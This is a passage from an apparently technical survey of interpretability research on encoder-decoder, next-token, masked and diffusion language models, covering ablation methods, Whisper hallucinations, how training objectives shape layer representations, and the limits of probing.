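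Researchers can also estimate the information without blocking anything. In *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020) subtract a translation model's loss from that of a separate language model with the same architecture as the decoder. They used European Parliament proceedings in 21 languages. The loss on an English sentence was 154.2 bits without a source sentence and 57.3 bits with one, averaged over 20 source languages. The source therefore supplied 96.9 bits on average, ranging from 86.5 for Dutch to 106.1 for Romanian.

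This comparison avoids unfamiliar replacements, but it uses two networks, so it does not show how much the translation model's own decoder depends on the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, raise a similar objection to an earlier method that trained a second decoder without access to the source. Even if the second decoder makes the same predictions, the main decoder may still use the source.

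Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, used a single network instead. To measure how much a translation model uses the sentences before the current one, they trained it to translate both with and without them. Because the model was also trained without context, any difference in loss comes from the context itself. Adding one previous sentence gave the largest gain, and further sentences added little.

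An experimenter could use the same method to train a decoder to work without its encoder, but the training might change how much the decoder relies on the encoder. Fernandes and colleagues found that hiding some words of the current sentence during training made their model use the surrounding sentences more.

### When the prefix already gives the answer

Suppose a decoder is translating "the United States of America" into German and has reached "die Vereinigten Staaten von". The prefix alone gives "Amerika" a probability of 0.90, and the encoder raises it to 0.95. For this word, the rise in loss after ideal blocking is only

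$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 0.054 \text{ nats}$$

The encoder's outputs may still identify the word exactly. If the prefix had given "Amerika" a probability of 0.05 and the encoder's outputs had raised it to 0.95, the word's log-probability would have risen by 2.94 nats. Sensitivity can therefore be low because the prefix is already informative, even when the encoder's outputs are informative and the decoder can use them.

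### What to put in place of the encoder's outputs

The three usual replacements remove different things, and each can add a signal that the decoder did not meet in training:

| Replacement | What it removes | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Everything in the output, including what all outputs have in common | A blank position that still takes up attention |
| Average vector | Whatever varies from input to input | A blend that no real input produces |
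| Vector from another input | Everything specific to this input | Realistic but false information |

In cross-attention without bias terms, a zero vector has a key and a value of zero. Its attention score is therefore 0 rather than minus infinity, so it still takes attention weight from other positions. If there is one blank position and the only visible position has a score of −2, the visible position gets a weight of 0.12 and the blank one gets 0.88. The decoder then receives the visible position's value at 12% of the strength it would have if the experimenter excluded the blank position from attention. Some of the rise in loss may come from this weakening.

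An average vector preserves what the outputs have in common, so it is less likely than zeros to push later layers into unfamiliar states. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this reason for regarding zeroing as the harsher method, and reports that more of the model had to be kept to preserve performance when zeros replaced the removed parts. But an average can also be unrealistic. If real outputs cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), their average is (0, 0), far from both. The average of outputs from one language may also still identify that language.

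A vector from another input looks realistic by itself but can mislead the decoder. Suppose the source word is equally likely to be "dog" or "cat", the prefix gives no hint, and the decoder normally gives the correct translation a probability of 0.99. Its loss is about 0.01 nats, while the best prediction from the prefix alone would have a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. With a vector from a randomly chosen sentence, the decoder gives the correct word a probability of 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half. The average loss is then 2.31 nats, so the sensitivity is more than three times the 0.69 nats of information that the source provides.

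Averaging the decoder's predictions, rather than the vectors, solves the problem in this example. The two predictions average to 0.5 for each word, which is the best prediction from the prefix alone. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that for an optimal model, this kind of averaging makes the change in loss equal to mutual information. The replacements must be plausible given everything the model still receives, including the prefix, and encoder outputs from random sentences often are not.

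*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes "deletion", the loss of information, from "spoofing", the harm done by a misleading or inconsistent replacement. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use gradient descent to find the constant replacement that does the least damage. No random replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from const
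replacements, and the best constant's loss is no higher than that average.

They tested this on attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Small, using a task that required choosing the right name to complete a sentence. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using its average, and 17.7% as much as using its value from another input. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from spoofing. The percentages may differ for encoder outputs, but the argument for using the best constant still holds. For a fair estimate, the experimenter should choose the constant on one set of texts and measure the loss on another.

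### Positions that carry the same information

Blocking one position measures only what that position adds to all the others. Suppose the encoder's outputs for both "dogs" and "bark" show that the subject is plural, and the decoder can get this from either. Blocking only one of them doesn't change the decoder's choice between a singular and a plural verb. If the two forms are equally likely given the rest of the input, blocking both raises the loss by 0.69 nats. Covert and colleagues describe the same problem for any two perfectly correlated inputs. They propose measuring how much each input adds to every possible subset of the others, then taking a weighted average. In this example, each position gets half of the 0.69 nats.

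The number of subsets doubles with every added position, so researchers have to sample them. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, sampled subsets for three speech models with 125 to 878 million parameters. They set each encoder output to zero with a probability of 0.7, repeated this 20,000 times, and measured the KL divergence between the decoder's predictions with and without the zeroed outputs. The divergence measures how much a prediction changes, whether or not it gets worse, and requires no reference transcript. On one GPU, computing the importance scores for a few hours of speech took 27 hours for the smallest model and 6 to 8 days for the largest.

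Papi and colleagues then compared these scores with the cross-attention weights, which take almost no extra computation to collect. The weights, averaged over layers, correlated with the scores at 0.52 to 0.75. The paper describes this as capturing 52–75% of the relevance, but squaring the correlations suggests that the weights account for about 27% to 57% of the variance in the scores. Cross-attention is only a rough guide to which encoder outputs the decoder depends on. The scores are imperfect too, because zeroing most of the outputs at once may disrupt the decoder.

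### Gradients

A gradient estimate takes less computation, because one backward pass measures how the loss responds to a small change in each encoder output. But Li and Janson point out that the gradient is only local information, which can be misleading in a highly nonlinear model.

Gradients can understate how far a decoder relies on its encoder. Suppose a decoder is choosing between two words that would have equal logits without the encoder, and the encoder adds 7 to the logit of the correct one. The correct word then has a probability of 0.9991, and the slope of the loss is only −0.0009 per unit of logit. Multiplying the slope by 7 gives an estimate that removing the encoder's contribution would raise the loss by 0.006 nats, but the actual increase would be 0.69 nats. The gradient is small because the decoder is nearly certain of the correct word, although all of that certainty comes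 from the encoder.

### Splitting a prediction between source and prefix

Voita and colleagues ask what share of a prediction comes from the source and what share from the prefix. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the prediction:

1. Give the logit of the model's top choice a relevance of 1.
2. Divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, which has relevance $\rho_j$, then (leaving out bias terms) it receives

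$$\rho_{i \leftarrow j} = \rho_j\,\frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, z_{kj})}$$

3. At each decoder layer, pass the part that belongs to cross-attention to the encoder, and trace it back to the source tokens.
4. Add up the relevance of the source tokens and of the prefix tokens. The two shares sum to 1.

For instance, suppose a unit with relevance 0.6 receives contributions of 3 from the encoder and 1 and −2 from the prefix. The encoder gets 0.45, the prefix's positive contribution gets 0.15, and its negative contribution gets nothing. Softmax and layer normalisation do not have this simple form, so Voita and colleagues use linear approximations for them.

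They trained English–French models on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs and averaged the shares over 1,000 test pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the model generated more of the translation, and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source tokens. During training, the source's share fell, then rose, then changed slowly.

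These shares do not measure how much a prediction would change without the source. In the "Amerika" example, the source could receive a large share even though the prefix alone gives nearly the same probability. The source's share is always 100% for the first token, because there is no prefix yet, even if the model begins most translations with the same word. The shares also depend on the rule for dividing relevance. Voita and colleagues ignored negative contributions because, in preliminary tests, weighting them equally with positive ones did not produce reasonable-looking patterns.

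### Reading encoder layers through the decoder

*DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) uses the decoder to examine what the encoder has computed by an intermediate layer. It applies the encoder's final normalisation to that layer's hidden states and gives them to the decoder in place of the encoder's usual outputs. The decoder then generates a complete answer, with no further training.

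Researchers asked three sizes of Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder trained to follow instructions, for the capitals of 193 countries. When the questions used normal capitalisation, all three models had an intermediate layer that gave more correct answers than the last layer. With lowercase questions, the last layer was best. For "What is the capital of Colombia?", layer 12 of the middle-sized model produced the correct answer, layer 19 produced "Buenos Aires", and the last layer, 24, was correct again.

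In NLLB, a translation model with 12 encoder layers, quality rose rapidly about halfway through the encoder for most of the languages tested, but not for translation into Xhosa and Zulu. Langedijk and colleagues connect this exception to *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, in which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues track contributions from both source and prefix and find evidence of low reliance on the source in such languages.

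These outputs are hard to interpret because the decoder contributes to them. Langedijk and colleagues also trained a small model to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Nearly all its wrong answers from intermediate layers were in the correct format, and the decoder produced well-formed answers even from random noise. A fluent output is therefore weak evidence that a layer encodes anything about the input. A bad output does not show that information is missing either, since an earlier layer may store it in a form the decoder never learned to read.

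Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, applied the same technique to the large version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The decoder produced nothing or only punctuation from most of the first 22 of the 32 encoder layers. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes began correctly and then invented the rest. For a recording that began "Yes, I need repose", it produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom" from layer 26.

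They also tested Qwen2-Audio, which feeds Whisper's encoder output into a decoder-only language model. Its earlier layers often led to memorised text. The sentence "Kids are talking by the door", possibly from a dataset of emotional speech, appeared at least once for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever their language.

### Decoders that neglect their input

In a variational autoencoder, neglecting the encoder can be the best solution to the training objective. The encoder turns a text $X$ into a distribution over vectors $Z$, and the decoder reconstructs the text from a sample. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty, the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed one. On average, the reconstruction error is at least $H(X \mid Z)$ and the penalty is at least $I(X;Z)$, so

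$$\text{loss} \ge H(X \mid Z) + I(X;Z) = H(X)$$

A decoder that models text perfectly from the prefix alone already achieves a loss of $H(X)$, with a penalty of zero if the encoder gives every text the same fixed distribution, so using $Z$ cannot lower the loss. When the decoder ignores $Z$ like this, it is called posterior collapse, and blocking $Z$ has no effect on the loss. Ordinary encoder-decoders have no such penalty, so their training does not favor discarding useful information in the same way.

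A translation model can still make little use of its source when the prefix is unusual. Voita and colleagues gave their model the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. Even one wrong token sharply reduced the source's share at all later positions. This fits a common explanation of hallucinated translations, which are fluent but unrelated to the source. The explanation is that the decoder always receives a correct prefix in training, so it does not learn to recover from its own mistakes. A model trained on whole translations it had generated itself kept the highest source share after a random prefix.

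Larger decoders may also need their encoders less. Zhang and colleagues tested their encoder-decoders, from 150 million to 8 billion parameters, with only one token in the encoder instead of 512 or 1,024. Predictions on short sequences became much worse, but the gap narrowed considerably as the models grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger decoders are better at predicting without help, though they did not test this separately.

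The clearest recent examples of fluent text with no basis in the input come from speech recognition. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, gave Whisper recordings without speech. The small version invented a transcript for 72.63% of them and the large one for 86.88%. When they altered the encoder's hidden states using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a combination of a few features, the rates fell to 14.11% and 27.33%, with only a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Changing the encoder's states prevented most of the hallucinations, so the decoder had not simply been ignoring its encoder.

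Glazer and colleagues found that a linear probe on Whisper's decoder could separate speech from other sounds with 100% accuracy at layers 10 to 28, even though they had focused on non-speech sounds that Whisper transcribed as coherent words. This may be another case of information that a model encodes but does not use properly. But the probe read the hidden state at the final token, after Whisper had written its transcript. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found that certain hallucinations recur often, so the probe may partly have detected typical invented phrases. Running the probe before the decoder writes its first word would help to separate the two explanations.

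Whisper also sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase. For 102 recordings prone to this, Glazer and colleagues intervened on each decoder layer, either zeroing a component's output or replacing it with its output for a clean recording. Changing the cross-attention in layer 23 stopped 76% of the repetitions, while changing self-attention or the feed-forward networks had no measurable effect. These loops therefore depend on what the decoder takes from its encoder, although they look like the output of a language model running on its own.

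Even a decoder that relies heavily on its encoder can write a likely word instead of the one in the recording, because the encoder also responds to context. Glazer and colleagues made 700 artificial recordings with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the more natural word in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio in 251. Replacing the outputs of parts of Whisper's encoder with their outputs for white noise corrected 130 of Whisper's 153 errors. They tried many replacements and examined only cases that Whisper had got wrong, so some of the corrections may be due to chance. Still, the result casts doubt on the usual assumption that the encoder represents only sound and only the decoder guesses from context.

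## How does the training objective change what each layer encodes?

An encoder trained to transcribe speech accurately can learn to predict words as well as represent sounds. To measure how much the training objective affects hidden states, researchers have to change the objective and keep the rest of the model the same.

### One Transformer, three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, came close to this. They trained models of the original Transformer's size on the same source sentences and from the same initial weights, but gave them different tasks. In "The dogs near the gate bark", the final hidden state for "dogs" has a different job in each:

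- In the translation model, it gives the decoder information about the source sentence.
- In the next-token model, it has to predict "near".
- In the masked-token model, it has to predict "dogs" itself, which the trainer may have hidden or replaced.

They wanted to know how much information each layer's hidden state carries about the word at its position. Since mutual information is very hard to estimate for vectors of 512 numbers, they replaced each vector with a label:

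1. They collected the hidden states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces.
2. At each layer, they sorted these states into 10,000 clusters of nearby vectors.
3. They calculated the mutual information between the word and the cluster's label, which can be at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits.

In the next-token model, information about the current word fell from layer to layer. It also fell in the translation encoder, but much less. In the masked model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

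The masked model receives an unaltered word as input and must also predict it, so this curve cannot show whether the model is remembering the word or predicting it. Voita and colleagues therefore repeated the test with randomly replaced words. If "green" replaces "dogs", the hidden state at first identifies "green". With depth, information about the replacement fell and information about the original rose. In the next-token model, information about the current word likewise fell as information about the next one rose.

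The results held for two language pairs, several dataset sizes and different random initialisations. They may not hold for larger decoders, because Rizwan and colleagues found that the accuracy of their word probes partly recovered after the middle layers instead of declining steadily.

### How information can fall and then rise

The data-processing inequality implies that a whole layer cannot hold more information about the input than the layer below it. A single position can gain information, however, because attention brings it in from other positions. Suppose position 1 holds a random bit $a$ and position 2 holds an independent random bit $b$. One layer swaps them, and the next swaps them back. Position 1 holds 1 bit of information about $a$ at first, 0 bits after the first swap, and 1 bit again after the second, while each layer as a whole holds 1 bit about $a$ throughout.

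Something similar must happen for the randomly replaced words. "Green" contains no information about "dogs", so the information about the original word must come from the context.

For unaltered words, another possible explanation is that clustering can miss information that is still in the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is +1 for "dogs" and −1 for "cats", and the second is +10 in questions and −10 in statements. Sorting these states into two clusters separates questions from statements, so the cluster label gives no information about the word, although the first coordinate identifies it exactly. If the next layer multiplies the first coordinate by 100, the clusters separate the words instead. The estimate then rises from 0 bits to 1, even though the hidden state contains 1 bit about the word in both layers.

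A cluster label is calculated from the hidden state, so with unlimited data its mutual information with the word could only underestimate the hidden state's. With limited data, the estimate can also be too high. A table of 1,000 words and 10,000 clusters has 10 million cells for 5 million occurrences, so some words and clusters will appear related by chance.

Voita and colleagues checked their curves by another method. They took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words, added the hidden states of words that a model might confuse with them, and counted how often a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The curves looked very similar. But nearest neighbours, like clusters, depend on distances, so this check has the same weakness. The safest conclusion is that a word's identity dominates the geometry of some layers more than others. A word can remain extractable even when its nearest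 neighbours include other words. Brunner and colleagues' linear map, for example, still matched 93% of tokens to their words at BERT's last layer.

In the next-token model, information about the following word replaced information about the current one. At higher layers, a state's nearest neighbours more often shared its following word and less often its preceding word. Voita and colleagues found a similar shift in grammatical information, using tags that describe what a word combines with on each side, such as a verb that takes a subject on its left and an object on its right. The next-token model first built up information about the left-hand part of the tag, then lost it while forming information about the right-hand part. The translation encoder kept much more information about a word's position in the sentence than the other two models.

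### Comparing layers by canonical correlation

Voita and colleagues also compared whole layers using a form of canonical correlation analysis that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the hidden states.

Changing the training objective changed the representations at a given layer much more than changing the initial weights did. In the translation encoder, each layer changed the hidden states less than the one before. The other two models had no such steady decline, which fits the idea that their upper layers further process the context to make a prediction.

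They then measured each word's influence by blocking the other words from attending to it at one layer and checking how much their hidden states changed. Rare words generally had more influence than common ones. This effect was extreme in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the next-token model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. When they retrained the translation and next-token models with 10% of the input words replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. The difference therefore came from corrupting the input rather than from training the model to restore it. When any input word may be wrong, the model learns not to rely too heavily on a single word before it has processed the context.

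The translation and masked models resembled each other more than either resembled the next-token model. But the next-token model could attend only to earlier words, while the other two could attend in both directions, and its objective concerned the next word rather than the current one. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences, so its best evidence about objectives is the comparison between the translation and masked models.

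### Why ready-made models are hard to compare

Published models usually differ in many ways besides their training objective, which complicates comparisons between them. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained linear probes for 58 properties of words, such as how concrete a word is or how early people learn it, on five encoders and five decoders. The best layer for a property was in the last fifth of the network 7.41% of the time for encoders and 0.86% for decoders.

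This comparison can't establish that next-token prediction pushes word meaning out of the final layers, because the encoders and decoders also differed in size and training data. The smallest decoder had 14 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as the largest encoder, and the decoders' hidden states were roughly three to five times as long. These percentages also depend on the use of selectivity, which subtracts the probe's score on shuffled labels. Without the subtraction, they become 29.66% for encoders and 0.52% for decoders.

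These problems affect some of the results less. In both groups, properties such as word frequency were most accessible in earlier layers than those where emotional tone or concreteness peaked. Because such different models share this ordering, it probably does not depend on one objective or attention pattern.

Attention also affects how much context a probe can use. In "Bark covers the oak", a probe for the meaning of "Bark" may do worse on a decoder because the helpful word, "oak", comes later. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) describes earlier work in which word meaning was most accessible around layers 6 to 8 of the 32 in Llama 2, while encoders' later layers were typically more informative. This contrast could come from the objective, the attention pattern or the placement of the test words. The entropy difference between BERT and Pythia is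 ambiguous in the same way.

### Encoders and decoders with the same recipe

Weller and colleagues trained Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders that avoids most of these problems because the two models in each pair differ only in attention pattern and objective. The models range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and most were trained on about 2 trillion tokens.

After this training, Weller and colleagues also trained each model on the other objective for 50 billion tokens, or about 2.5% of the original amount. (The largest pair received about a third as much in both stages.) These are the scores at 400 million parameters:

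| Model | Retrieval | MNLI | Generative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 42.2 | 91.3 | 48.2 |
| Decoder | 39.9 | 88.2 | 53.1 |
| Decoder retrained as an encoder | 41.4 | 87.6 | 48.4 |
| Encoder retrained as a decoder | 39.7 | 89.4 | 49.1 |

Retraining the decoder as an encoder closed about two thirds of its gap with the encoder in retrieval, which means finding passages that answer a query. At 1 billion parameters, it closed more than nine tenths. It did not narrow the gap on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Retraining the encoder as a decoder closed less than a fifth of its gap with the decoder on generative tasks.

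The average for generative tasks doesn't show that the better model varied by task. The 400-million-parameter encoder scored 35.6 on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, compared with 33.6 for the decoder. On TriviaQA, which requires a model to produce a fact, the encoder scored 6.4 and the decoder 18.3. The encoder had to generate text by filling in mask symbols placed at the end, and this awkward procedure may account for some of its deficit.

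The models differed most on a test of whom a pronoun refers to. The encoder was right 70.3% of the time, while the other three models scored between 54.0% and 55.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining therefore removed the encoder's advantage and did not give the decoder a similar one.

These are all task scores, so they show that the pairs differ but not which layers differ. Weller and colleagues released more than 200 training snapshots, which would make a layer-by-layer study possible, but no one seems to have published probes of the pairs' hidden states yet.

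### Does it help to start with next-token prediction?

Another controlled study seems to contradict the Ettin results. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. Among models trained with a single objective, those trained with masking generally did better on classification, question answering and retrieval. Models trained with next-token prediction did as well or better at labelling individual words, and they learned faster at first. But with a fixed training budget, the best results came from next-token prediction followed by masking. Further masked training also helped a next-token model more than it helped a model trained with masking from the start.

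Weller and colleagues suggest that this is because the models were trained on only 100 billion tokens. Next-token prediction calculates a loss at every position, while masked-token prediction calculates one only at the positions selected for masking, so next-token prediction has an advantage when data are limited.

The length of the second stage may also matter. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used masking for at least a quarter of the training budget in their main two-stage runs, and for about a third of the total in the longest test of further training. The Ettin decoders had only 2.5% more training in which to adapt. The two studies are compatible if early next-token training is useful but a model needs substantial masked training afterwards.

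Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, examined the internals of models that had switched training objectives. They trained a 22-layer French encoder on biomedical text, using next-token prediction for 10 billion tokens and then masking for another 1 billion. A comparison model used masking throughout. The model that switched averaged 61.6 on eight biomedical tasks, and the comparison model averaged 58.9.

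Centred kernel alignment measures how similarly two models' layers arrange the same texts. By this measure, the two models differed 5 to 44 times as much in layers 0 to 7 as two masked models trained with different random seeds. In higher layers, the difference was about the same as between seeds. The changes in the lower layers persisted even when the final masked stage was as long as the next-token stage.

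Freezing layers showed which changes mattered:

| Layers frozen | Stage | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.6 |
| 0–7 | Next-token training | 59.3 |
| 8–14 | Next-token training | 61.2 |
| 0–7 | Final masked training | 61.2 |

The model therefore had to change its lower layers during next-token training to get most of the benefit. But copying those layers into the comparison model did not help. On the task with the largest gap, copying them lowered that model's linear-probe score from 32.8 to 31.9, while the model that had switched scored 39.9. The upper layers had evidently adapted to the new lower ones, so the lower layers alone did not account for the improvement.

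Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the changes to the fact that next-token prediction computes a loss at every position. Their experiment does not isolate this cause, because switching objectives also changed the attention pattern and which word the model predicts. A direct test would be to compute the next-token loss at only 30% of positions, the same share that was masked in the comparison model's main training stage.

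### Encoder and decoder layers in code models

Encoder-decoder models offer a different comparison, since both halves train together on the same data. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, tested two such models for computer code, PLBART and CodeT5. They trained linear probes on every layer and compared the best encoder layer with the best decoder layer. The error rates for three of their eight tasks were:

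| Task | PLBART encoder | PLBART decoder | CodeT5 encoder | CodeT5 decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the variable declared? | 4.2% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| How are two values linked? | 16.7% | 19.1% | 16.1% | 23.0% |
| Is this the wrong variable? | 8.0% | 11.2% | 4.6% | 17.6% |

The encoder did better than the decoder, or about as well, on nearly every task. PLBART's decoder was slightly better at one task, estimating the depth of a program's syntax tree.

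The decoders likely make more errors partly because their hidden states have to help predict the next token, while the encoders' have to represent the input. Blocked attention to later code cannot fully explain the errors. A programmer can tell whether a variable is declared from the preceding code, yet CodeT5's decoder made over four times as many errors on this task as its encoder. The decoder can also draw on the whole program through cross-attention. The gap between encoder and decoder may be wider in CodeT5 than in PLBART partly because CodeT5's encoder is also trained to identify variable and function names.

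The best layer also depended on how closely a task resembled pretraining. In the models Troshin and Chirkova compared layer by layer, middle layers were usually best for syntax and data flow. The last layers were best for predicting a variable's hidden name, which is nearly the same task as predicting a masked token. In the 2019 masked model, word identity likewise returned in the upper layers.

### Diffusion models

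Most diffusion language models learn as BERT does, by filling in masked tokens. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) measured how much each layer changes the direction of a hidden state. In LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, the states at neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity above 0.95 throughout layers 1 to 13. Qwen2.5, a next-token model, had no such stretch.

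The researchers also skipped layers that changed the hidden states little. LLaDA kept 94% of its score on school math problems without 6 of its 32 layers, while Qwen2.5 kept only 42% without 4 of its 28. These layers therefore seem partly redundant in LLaDA.

Cosine similarity can exaggerate redundancy, though. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.99, but without the first coordinate they are perpendicular. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found that LLaDA has such a coordinate, which stays very large for all tokens through the first half of the network. Leaving it out of the calculation reduced the similarity between layers, but LLaDA's layers remained more alike than those of Llama 3.1 8B. LLaDA still depends on this coordinate. Removing it from the model reduced accuracy on a small set of math problems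 from 83% to 0% and made LLaDA repeat the same word endlessly, while removing Llama's largest coordinate lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

LLaDA and Llama have nearly the same architecture but different training data. Conzelmann and colleagues therefore trained two models with 160 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, one by diffusion and one by next-token prediction. They averaged the cosine similarities among the first four layers and among the last four:

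| Model | First four layers | Last four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.877 | 0.787 |
| Next-token | 0.818 | 0.829 |

Each average covers 16 values, which appear to include each layer's similarity to itself. Without those four values of 1, the averages for the first four layers would be 0.836 and 0.757, a somewhat larger difference than in the table. Neither small model had an enormous coordinate like LLaDA's, so the early layers of a diffusion model can be more alike even without one.

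Conzelmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the objective, but diffusion models normally attend in both directions, so the attention pattern probably changed too.

Dream-7B shows that a model's earlier training also matters. Its developers started from Qwen2.5's weights and continued with diffusion training. Goel et al. and Conzelmann et al. both found that its layers still resembled Qwen's much more than LLaDA's. Bidirectional attention and diffusion training are therefore not enough to produce LLaDA's pattern in a model that has already learned to predict the next token.

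### Objective or attention pattern?

Part of the difference between an encoder's and a decoder's hidden states can come from attention alone, without any training. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) considers attention in which every score is zero, so each position takes the average of the values it can attend to. Suppose three tokens have values of 3, 6 and 0. With attention in both directions, every position gets the average of all three, which is 3. With causal attention, the positions get 3, 4.5 and 3. The original values can be recovered from the causal averages but not from the bidirectional ones. Real models also add each result to the incoming hidden state, which preserves much of what the averages lose.

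The attention pattern also affects how well a model performs. Zhang and colleagues found that a decoder-only model improved significantly when they let it attend in both directions within the input during instruction tuning, without changing its pretraining objective. But when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned all their models with bidirectional attention, those pretrained by masking still did better on most kinds of task. Some of the difference therefore depends on how a model was pretrained, not just on which words it can see during the task.

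In masked models, information about word identity falls and then returns across the layers. This is the clearest effect of the training objective, because the translation encoder had the same attention pattern and showed no such return. The objective probably also explains why the next-token model shifts from encoding the current word to encoding the next one. Causal attention does not require a hidden state to lose information about its own word, but the objective rewards information about the next word.

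It remains uncertain what caused LLaDA's similar early layers, the encoders' advantage on MNLI and the lasting changes after a period of next-token training, because the objective and the attention pattern changed together. Ordinary next-token prediction requires causal attention, but masked prediction can use it too. A masked model with causal attention would differ from a next-token model only in its objective, and from an ordinary masked model only in its attention pattern, so probing all three would separate the effects of the two.

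## Does a high probe score predict what a model does?

Comparing layers shows where a property is easy to extract. Researchers often infer from this that the model relies on the property. If the inference were sound, models would not encode properties that are useless for their task, and models with higher probe scores would do better at tasks that depend on the property.

### Properties that a task does not need

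In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether models encode properties that don't help with their task. They trained models on pairs from MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. From its 392,702 training pairs, they selected 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in this set, it could not help a model choose an answer. They built one similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained models on random samples of the same size, in which tense and number varied.

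They then trained a small neural network to identify each property from the models' sentence vectors. These are its accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, where chance is 50%:

| Property | Starting word vectors | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | Pretrained | 79.5% | 78.8% |
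| Object number | Pretrained | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Tense | Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | Random | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | Random | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Probe scores were almost the same whether or not the task could use the property. The choice of starting word vectors affected the scores much more. Pretrained vectors already contain information about tense and number, so a probe on the finished model partly measures what was learned in an earlier training task.

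The automatic labels for tense and number agreed with those of an established probing benchmark on only 88% to 89% of sentences, so the training sets probably included some pairs with the wrong tense or number. The experiment shows that the probe's accuracy would have been about the same whether or not the ordinary models used tense, but it doesn't show that they ignored it.

Ravichander and colleagues removed the labelling problem by using artificial strings. The model had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b started with the same letter. They inserted a "c" after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance.

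### Why training need not delete useless information

Training lowers a model's loss, and deleting useless information often doesn't lower it. Suppose a model answers yes or no from the score $z = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2$. The coordinate $h_1$ determines the right answer, and $h_2$ is randomly +1 or −1. Let $p$ be the model's probability for "yes", and let $y$ be 1 if "yes" is correct and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the loss with respect to $h_2$ is

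$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_2} = (p - y)\,w_2$$

Once $w_2$ is zero, this gradient is zero too. The model's output no longer depends on $h_2$, but the loss does not train the earlier layers to stop computing it.

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons. First, transformer layers add their results to the incoming vector, which tends to preserve what was there. Second, a general-purpose model has to handle questions it has not yet received. In a decoder, later positions can attend to earlier hidden states, so a detail that is useless for the next word may matter in the next paragraph.

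A smaller network can retain less of the information its task doesn't require. When Ravichander and colleagues reduced the width of their recurrent network from 600 units towards 10, it remained about as accurate at comparing first letters, but the probe got worse at detecting the "c".

### Syntax probes and grammar tests

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether probe scores predict behaviour, using 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 decoders, 7 encoders and 4 encoder-decoders.

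Their probes try to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dogs near the gate bark", "dogs" is linked directly to "bark". "Gate" stands next to "bark" but is two links away, because it depends on "dogs". The structural probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes squared distances between hidden states match the number of links $d_{ij}$ between words, by minimising the average of

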